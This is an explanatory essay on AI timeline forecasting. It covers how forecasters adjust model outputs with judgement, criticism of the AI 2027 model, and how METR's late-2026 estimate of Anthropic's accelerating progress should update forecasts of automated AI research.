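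Halstead also set limits on the time each run could take to get from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each run a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a wait longer than five years, since only half of the runs allow one, and quarters the chance of one longer than ten. He also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, because the model may leave out research steps that must happen one after another. This removes a quarter of the waits shorter than six months.

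The group's corrections over these eight months fall into four types:

| Type | What the forecaster does | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Moves dates earlier or later | Kokotajlo's one month in August 2026 | The model omits something with a known direction |
| Widening | Moves probability from the middle to both ends | Kokotajlo in December 2025 | She distrusts the model but doesn't know which way it errs |
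| Reweighting | Counts some runs more than others | Halstead's dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI | A new view of one event should affect later ones |
| Capping | Limits how long or short a stage can be | Halstead's two-, five- and ten-year limits | A missing process makes extreme values implausible |

Most real corrections combine several of these. In December, Lifland shifted the median and stretched the late end of the distribution much more.

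Kokotajlo's one-month shift came from a separate forecasting method. He compared actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that the world was moving at about 75% of its pace. The scenario has AI automating coding 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of that pace, this takes 28 months, which gives August 2027. His published median was November, so the model must have given about December, and he moved roughly a quarter of the way toward August. He considered no other argument strong enough to move him significantly away from the model.

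### When one intuition enters twice

The model's output already contains a lot of the forecaster's judgement, although she makes all these corrections as if the two were separate.

In spring 2026, for example, both forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mainly by changing inputs. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because newly tested AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend of recent years.

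Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

Opus 4.6 therefore affected his estimates of both how fast the trend was moving and how far it had to go. This could be legitimate, because its test results show how long a task it can complete, while using it for real work might show that a given horizon is worth more than he had thought. But if it impressed him mainly by handling long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

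A reader of the update asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differed. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's inputs and replaced them with his own, one after another:

| Inputs, each at its median | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| The same, with horizons doubling every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| The same, with a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
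| Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two inputs account for the entire 18-month difference between the model's dates, and one of them accounts for 14 months. That input is a guess about how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its programmers. The two men's guesses differed by a factor of 125, though both had thought about it carefully. Lifland attributed this to disagreements about how reliable the AI would have to be and how to measure the length of tasks that many people work on at once.

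Kokotajlo's and Lifland's published medians were about two years apart, which is half a year more than the inputs explain. Lifland guessed that the biggest cause of that extra half-year was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

This feeling very likely influenced the inputs. Someone who feels that coding agents are nearly good enough will find a one-year requirement plausible, while someone who feels they are far from it will prefer a century. If either forecaster then adjusts the model's date to reflect the same feeling, they count it twice, once in the input and again in the correction.

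Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by some date, and her experience with coding agents is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. That experience should raise her odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. If she lets it influence an input to the model and then adjusts the output for it too, her odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%.

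Forecasters can use judgement both inside and outside the model as long as they do so for different reasons. Halstead, for example, worried that agents' poor judgement would hold back coding, but he pointed out that the trend in coding uplift already reflected this problem, because it had made AI less useful all along. The model's date needed correcting only for the chance that the problem would get worse relative to technical skill.

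### titotal's criticism

In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most thorough criticism of the group's use of judgement, which concerns its older model. Titotal examined the code for *AI 2027*'s timeline and argued that the model's precise-looking results came mostly from choices with little evidence behind them.

One of those choices was the superexponential curve, to which the authors gave a 45% probability. It made each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

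4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever it is today. Starting from 15 minutes, an AI needs about 16 doublings to reach a horizon of ten working years, which takes 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times less, it would need about 52 doublings, which would take 45 months. This difference in starting point changes the date by only eight months, so the model's forecast depends little on the current state of AI. The date depends largely on the 10%, which was a single value with no uncertainty around it.

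titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data couldn't decide between them, so whoever chose the curve had largely chosen the forecast.

The version of the model that its authors preferred had a different problem. Its description included a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human result. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he explained that the fit had informed his estimate. titotal at first accused the model's authors of leaving the hand-entered dates out of their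 description, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought that readers would get the wrong impression.

In a joint reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the mistakes and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and apologised for a widely shared graph that didn't represent a typical run of the model. They initially said that none of this would significantly change their overall median, then added that it plausibly would. That July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

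Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a model could include effects that can't be measured. There are no good data on how much AI will speed up research in two years, but leaving that effect out of a model means assuming it is zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one than a forecaster's estimate. Lifland strongly favoured letting forecasters go beyond the data when they set inputs. He and Kokotajlo considered their model the least bad one available and thought that publishing it let other people find its faults, as titotal had done.

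titotal's original post had already objected to people basing life decisions on models like this one, and had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Another reader, responding to the authors' reply, didn't accept being the least bad as a good defence. If someone picks a curve that is very sensitive to its inputs, this reader argued, and then picks inputs that feel right, they "might as well draw the graph by hand".

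That goes too far, because nobody could have traced 14 months of disagreement to a single number if Kokotajlo and Lifland had drawn their curves by hand. But the reader was right about how much evidence such a curve provides. If the inputs are hunches, the output follows from them and should persuade only people who share them.

Kokotajlo says the group writing *AI 2027* chose 2027 because it was his median when the project began, based on general arguments and a crude early model. More detailed modelling later helped push his median back to 2028. The group kept the original date because rewriting the scenario would have taken a long time, but said it would have done so if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model was therefore partly a useful check on a view he already held, but the resulting agreement isn't independent support for that view.

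### Setting inputs without seeing the result

The group acknowledged that its members may have favored inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to prevent this by choosing inputs without looking at the results, though Lifland made an exception for coding uplift.

He had been more careful with the superexponential trend. He told AXRP that he first wrote down how much harder he thought it was to get from one time horizon to another, without knowing what his answers would imply for the model's input, and then looked for the input value that best fitted those answers. He also gave some weight to how well the curve matched past data, though he was unsure about this, because his main reason for expecting a superexponential trend didn't depend on those data.

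Choosing inputs without seeing the resulting date prevents a forecaster from adjusting them until the date looks right. She can still favor inputs that move the date in the direction she prefers, because anyone who knows the model knows that a longer required horizon means a later date. Lifland called the dependence on people's intuitions an unavoidable problem until forecasters find a trend that most of them would extend in the same way.

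As another precaution, forecasters can check whether a much simpler model gives a similar answer. METR's simpler model has eight inputs and leaves out time horizons and research taste. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI has automated rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. If AI has automated a share f of the work, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far, which is 2x at 50% automation and 100x at 99%.

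A hand calculation roughly reproduces the result. METR assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. In the middle of METR's ranges, getting from there to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. In METR's model, training compute grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate the increase takes a little under six years, until late 2031. The full simulation, in which growth in compute and staff slows after 2029, gives a median of late 2032.

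This is close to Lifland's mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, even though METR left out the time horizons that made the larger model sensitive. But Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, so the two models share many assumptions. He spent about 15 hours on the work and didn't put much weight on the exact date. The comparison is good evidence that the larger model's forecast doesn't depend on its most doubtful input, but weak evidence that the forecast is right.

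### A procedure for adjusting a model

A reader who wants to turn a model's output into her own forecast could proceed as follows.

1. Before running the model, write down a rough distribution for a precisely defined milestone, with the main reasons for it. This shows later how much the model changed her mind.
2. Choose the inputs without looking at the resulting dates, and note the reason for each.
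3. Run the full simulation and record the probability for several years, including late ones. Then change the most influential inputs one at a time to see which guesses the answer depends on.
4. List what the model leaves out. For each item, write down whether it makes this particular milestone earlier or later, and look through the notes from step 2 to see whether an input already reflects it. Cross out anything that does.
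5. Apply each remaining item to the runs it would affect. Delay or speed up some of them, or cap the length of a stage, instead of moving the median by a number that feels right.
6. Allow for unknown faults by mixing the result with the forecast she would make if the model were no use.
7. Compare the answer with a simpler model and with the distribution from step 1. If the corrections have brought her back exactly to where she started, she should go through them again, because she may have been choosing them to get there.

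As an example of steps 5 and 6, suppose a model gives a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, 60% by 2030, 72% by 2032 and 85% by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a data shortage will delay it by three years, and none of her inputs reflects this. She therefore adds three years to a random quarter of the runs. For 2030, the other runs keep their 60% chance, while the delayed runs have the 30% chance that the model gave for 2027. She also thinks there is a 15% chance that the model is useless, in which case she would say 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035.

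| Automated Coder by the end of | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 60% | 85% |
| After allowing for a data shortage | 53% | 82% |
| After also allowing for unknown faults | 49% | 77% |

If she publishes all three rows, a reader who isn't worried about data can take that correction out and keep the other.

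## What should change when new evidence contradicts the model?

When a measurement contradicts a model, a forecaster can change the model's inputs, keep only the simulations that agree with the measurement, replace the model, or give the measurement little weight. The choice should depend mainly on how precise the measurement is and whether it bears on the event she is forecasting. The AI Futures Project faced this choice in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Under the group's model, such a speedup was very unlikely. Its members tried several of these responses at once, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was already the earliest, moved it about a year earlier.

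### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work for free. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

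Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that a figure near 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that restriction.

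The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which allowed METR to include models the company never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gave 1.4x. METR had two possible explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

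METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was to protect details that could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

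Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation shows how much the result depends on the two estimates behind it:

| Overall pace, compared with the past | Pace due to AI, if AI's share is 50% | Pace due to AI, if AI's share is 80% |
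|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

A speed-up of 1.7x would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo judged that events were moving at only about 75% of the scenario's pace. His distribution, the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November.

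### Changing the inputs

A forecaster should change an input when new evidence measures it directly, as when Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time of time horizons in spring 2026. METR's estimate of the pace of progress is harder to use this way because that pace is an output of the model. The forecaster has to infer the inputs from the pace, and many combinations of inputs could produce the same one.

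Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, worked backwards to estimate the speed of Anthropic's researchers. Effective compute grows when developers use more training compute and when researchers improve the algorithms. If training compute stays on trend, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they normally supply two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra's own estimate was also 2.5x to 3x, which she widened to 2x to 3x to allow for doubts about METR's figures.

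Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments are about equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments also stays on trend, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raised this to perhaps 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. She compares this to researchers having ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times faster.

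The assumption about compute for experiments is the weak point. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experimental compute, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Doubling the compute for experiments in Cotra's formula halves the labour speed-up it requires, from 4–9x to 2–4.5x. Tadepalli used a more detailed model by Greenblatt and found that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 31% of a doubling, more than the 20% that METR's estimate leaves for everything except AI.

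Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. This partly supports METR, since AI would then be the indirect cause of the extra experiments. But the direct cause still matters for the forecast, because a company can move compute from other uses to experiments only until it has none left to move, whereas AI that speeds up research can help build AI that speeds it up further.

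### Keeping only the simulations that fit

Lifland and colleagues also used a method that doesn't require choosing which input was wrong. They left the model and its ranges of inputs alone and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, a procedure called filtering. It has four steps:

1. Run the model thousands of times, drawing every input from its range.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up progress in each run in November 2026.
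3. Discard the runs in which that figure doesn't match 1.7x.
4. Read the dates of later milestones from the runs that remain.

The remaining runs also show which inputs could have produced the observed pace. If most of them have an unusually high value for one input, the evidence has raised the forecaster's estimate of that input without a separate adjustment.

The group's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which AI can fully automate AI research, was February 2027 in the filtered runs, only three months after the update. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

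Outside evidence casts some doubt on that implication. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in tests METR published in November. Neither result measures research taste directly, but both suggest that AI in many of the surviving runs had better judgement than real AI did.

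The group then added a second filter, requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, which made the forecast later. Between those two months, the extra speed due to AI rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. In most of the runs that matched only the November figure, AI's contribution had been growing even faster than that. Many runs that continue this faster growth after November reach full automation very soon.

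#### Why a noisy measurement needs weights

Matching runs to 1.7x treats METR's estimate as exact. If the true figure might be 1.3x, a run with 1.3x should count for less than a run with 1.7x, but it shouldn't be discarded. The forecaster can weight each run by its likelihood, which is the probability that METR would have reported its estimate if that run were the real world.

The following invented example has only four kinds of run. The weights suit a measurement that is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. That error size is roughly right if METR's range of 1.3x to 3x has about an 80% chance of containing the true value.

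| Speed-up due to AI | Share of runs before | Weight | Share of runs after | Superhuman AI Researcher by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 45% | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |
| 1.3x | 38% | 0.6 | 46% | 15% |
| 1.5x | 14% | 0.9 | 25% | 35% |
| 1.7x | 3% | 1 | 6% | 80% |

To get each new share, the forecaster multiplies the old share by the weight, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Before the report, the model gives a 15% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. That chance rises to 80% if she keeps only the runs with 1.7x, but to 22% if she weights all the runs.

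The gap is so large because 1.7x was very unlikely under the model. An imprecise measurement of 1.7x is therefore more likely to be an overestimate of a true value like 1.3x or 1.5x than to be correct. For the same reason, a doctor who gets a positive result for a rare disease orders another test.

However, the 22% is too low for someone who doubts the model, because it depends on the model's original shares. A forecaster who had thought all four speeds equally likely would reach 44% with the same weights. So how much METR's estimate should change a forecaster's view depends on how much she trusted the model's low probability for such a speed-up.

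### Replacing the model

A forecaster who sees her model fail should trust it less, but how much less depends again on the precision of the evidence. Suppose she trusts the model at 80%, and her alternative is to consider the four speeds in the example equally likely. If she knew for certain that the speed-up was 1.7x, the model would have given this a 3% chance and the alternative 25%. Her trust in the model would fall to

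(0.8 × 3%) / (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25%) = 32%

Because METR's estimate is imprecise, it lowers credence in the model only to about 74%. The model's runs have an average weight of 0.50, not much below the alternative's 0.69, because the estimate is fairly compatible with speeds that the model predicted. One surprising estimate is therefore a good reason to look for mistakes in a model, but not to discard it.

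Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both the model's inputs and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Filtering can give them only limited help, because it chooses among the histories that a model can produce and can't repair a flaw that all those histories share.

The group therefore compared the filtered result with several simpler methods:

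| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
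| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the inputs. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which is more cautious than the full model's assumption, but it still gives a date in 2027. The method in the third row gives December if employees' estimates of their speed-up are accurate, and July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year earlier.

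The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year. That forecast assumes AI can keep accelerating software research without more hardware, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about this assumption.

The simple methods don't depend on the full model's 33 inputs, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 shows that the early date isn't just a quirk of that model. But they aren't independent of each other or of METR's report. Several rely on Anthropic's capabilities index, and others on Anthropic's own account of how much AI helps its staff. If Anthropic's recent progress has another cause, most of the dates in the table are too early.

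### Discounting the evidence

After METR published its report, the blogger Nostalgebraist proposed such a cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. But progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. It sped up about twofold in late 2025, which is visible in the public index without any internal data.

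Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, at different times. Nostalgebraist argues that if AI coding agents had caused a further acceleration, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may simply have learned to do large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

This explanation fits METR's finding that its estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models, and METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had evidence against Nostalgebraist's explanation.

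Progress may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this is arguable from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. With AI responsible for 80% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be 1.5x. In the invented example, lowering the reading from 1.7x to 1.5x would move a lot of weight back to slower runs.

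#### Can AI really be making researchers ten times faster?

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings. In an earlier explanation of the report, he showed that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Greenblatt's model gave an overall speed-up of about 1.6x. He later decided that a sevenfold speed-up for researchers was implausible.

Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out Greenblatt's model. In it, he said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe the 4x figure, but he thought that figure very unlikely. It refers to what he calls serial labour acceleration, which means everyone works faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

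Tadepalli calculated that, with a 7x acceleration, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubted that its researchers would agree. The 98% figure makes sense if speeding people up is so much more useful than adding people that making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people. A company would then give up 48 of every 49 researchers to keep the AI.

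OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind in a survey. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that these answers imply an acceleration of only about 1.3x. The same rule also gives about 1.3x for headcount, since √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.29. In Greenblatt's model, an acceleration of that size speeds up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x.

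This survey is better evidence than the Slack polls because it asks researchers what they would sacrifice. People may give too high a figure when asked for a multiple, and Tadepalli suspects that few who say they are 12 times as productive would say they are 1,100% more productive. He said AI had let him write his explanation of METR's report five times as fast, in eight hours instead of a full working week, but that this was not typical of his work.

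The survey's 1.3x also leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave, since that model was already useful for research. This omission is less important because METR's baseline also includes months in which researchers had useful AI. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's researchers may get less from their models than Anthropic's researchers get from theirs. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

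METR's trial found people 1.8 times as fast with Anthropic's Fable 5 as with its older Opus 4.6, which gives a separate rough check. If Anthropic's internal models gave a total speed-up of 10x, and the trial's result applied to research in general, Opus 4.6 and the improvements since Fable 5 would have to account for the remaining factor of 5.6. That is possible, but it would be a large gain to get from an early-2026 model and a few months of progress. The trial used one task with a clearly measurable result, which is probably the kind of work where better AI helps most.

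If the labour speed-up is much lower than 10x, another part of Cotra's reasoning must also be wrong. AI's share of the acceleration could be smaller than 80%, the index could overstate Anthropic's progress, or labour could matter more than her formula assumes. The 1.7x figure would still hold only in the last case.

Tadepalli's other evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. In November its new Gemini 4 models did very well on benchmarks, although many people, including Tadepalli, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models. If a company's rate of progress now depended mainly on AI assistance, it is hard to see how a company with weaker assistance caught up. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on the models it uses internally.

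### How far the forecasts moved

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, he, Lifland and their colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They said METR's report was the biggest single reason. They warned that their modelling might contain errors because they wanted to publish quickly, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

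Cotra called superintelligence within a year the "naive extrapolation" if acceleration keeps compounding. Mowshowitz thought the group was moving in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Mowshowitz's figure seems easier to defend than the filtered model's median of February 2027, which requires the speed-up to be close to 1.7x, AI to have caused most of it, and AI's contribution to keep growing. Each is plausible, but METR says the first two are uncertain. A forecaster who gives some weight to a 1.3x speed-up and to Nostalgebraist's explanation can still end up with dates much earlier than the August forecasts.

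#### From AI research to everything else

The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli's objection is strongest here. METR studied how quickly Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, not whether an AI that automates AI research would soon master law, management or biology. People who expect a long delay usually think developers will struggle to collect training data in other fields, or to train AI on tasks where success is hard to judge, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds about that.

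Filtering the model's runs hides this gap. Because the model links the two milestones, keeping only the runs in which AI research accelerates early also moves the forecast date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI earlier, even though the new evidence is only about AI research.

Separating the two steps shows how much this matters. Suppose she gives a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives by then, a 70% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI does too. Her probability for the later milestone is 0.7 × 70%, or 49%. If she finds the data problem convincing and lowers the second figure to 20%, that probability falls to 14%. METR's report gives her a reason to raise the first figure but provides no evidence about the second.

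#### Counting the news only once

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his timeline after METR's report because he had already made large ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Opus 5.5. In another document, it put the acceleration on its index at about 1.7x, which METR raised to 1.9x by including more unreleased models. Anthropic had written in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than 2x, and according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

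A forecaster who had accepted those statements should have changed her forecast less in November than one who had ignored them, because METR's index result uses much of the same data. She learned mainly that outsiders had examined the evidence and mostly agreed. Their agreement is still some evidence, since Anthropic has reasons to describe its own products as powerful. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, so the same report gave him much more reason to change his forecast.

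Part of the disagreement should become easier to settle in 2027. If Nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line at about the current pace. If AI's contribution keeps doubling every 3.3 months, as the group's figures for May and November imply, AI will speed up progress by about 3.4x in May 2027, twice the 1.7x of November. A difference that large should be visible even in an index as noisy as Anthropic's.

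## Have models or judgement-adjusted forecasts done better so far?

As of early December 2026 nobody has built an Automated Coder, so we can't yet tell whether forecasts of that milestone, or of any later one, are right. The years without transformative AI do provide a little evidence. In 2022 Cotra gave it a 10% chance of arriving by about 2026. Its absence is 1.1 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 1% as under hers (0.99 / 0.90), which only slightly favours the sceptic.

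Researchers can already check a model's inputs, such as how fast algorithms improve, and intermediate predictions, such as a benchmark score at the end of a given year. A forecaster could do well on both and still get the milestone wrong, because neither tests the compute requirement.

Models are easier to check than human judgement, because anyone can rerun an old model with corrected inputs, or test a curve on data it wasn't fitted to, as Epoch AI did when it compared straight-line and accelerating trends in AI capabilities. Cotra can't redo her 2020 judgement in the same way, because she can't forget what she has learned since. Comparing models with judgement-adjusted forecasts therefore has to rely on the forecasts that people happened to write down.

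Of the dates that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predicted for AI from the brain's computing power, only Moravec's 2010 has passed, and it was wrong. He had already moved it to 2040 in 1999. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record because Kurzweil's and Legg's dates in the late 2020s still look reasonable, but that scores them against what people now expect.

### How the biological anchors model held up

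Cotra's model has been tested the longest. In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares its inputs with what happened. He uses a 2025 report card in which John Crox checked a later model by Davidson, which borrows much from Cotra's, against measurements from Epoch AI.

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation well, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs. Their large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3 times.

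Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it actually grew 10.7x. The 10.7x is the product of 3.6x more physical compute and 3x better algorithms. His figure for the forecast may be a slip, since it is the same as his figure for physical compute alone. Crox compared measured growth of about 12x with 2.5x in Davidson's model, and Cotra's inputs for the years just after 2025 multiply to about 2.4x. The forecasts may therefore have underestimated growth by more than Alexander concludes.

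He describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At steady growth, the wait is 12 divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to gain twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Davidson's model, according to Crox) | 0.40 | 30 |
| 3.6x (expected, according to Alexander) | 0.56 | 22 |
| 10.7x (measured, according to Alexander) | 1.03 | 12 |
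| 12x (measured, according to Crox) | 1.08 | 11 |

With Alexander's figures, the faster growth moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change. Raising its growth rate alone from 1.3x to 3x increases overall growth from 3.6x to 8.3x and shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. Even at 3.6x, the calculation gives an earlier date than Cotra's 2052, partly because it ignores her cap on spending.

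#### The untested requirement

Alexander's impression is that Cotra's anchors match how far AI seems to have come and how far it still has to go, but the compute requirement itself remains almost untested. If effective compute started at about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew 10.7x a year, it passed the median of the human-lifetime anchor, 10^28, around 2025. Transformative AI didn't follow, which is evidence against that anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5% weight. At the same pace, effective compute would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031.

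He also thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is how long an AI must act during training before it gets feedback, with METR's, which is the length of task that the trained AI can complete. An AI trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. The short-horizon anchor won't be properly tested until developers reach its compute requirement.

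### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's basic calculation and adds the effect of AI on its own development. AI takes over cognitive tasks gradually as effective compute grows, whereas in Cotra's model it contributes nothing below a single threshold.

His best guess was that going from AI that can perform 1% of tasks to AI that can perform 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. As AI performs more of them, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and investors notice and spend more. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI perform still more tasks.

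Open Philanthropy's summary of the model gives a median of three years for the last four orders of magnitude, an average growth rate of about 21x a year. At the model's starting rate of 2.5x a year, the same growth would take ten years.

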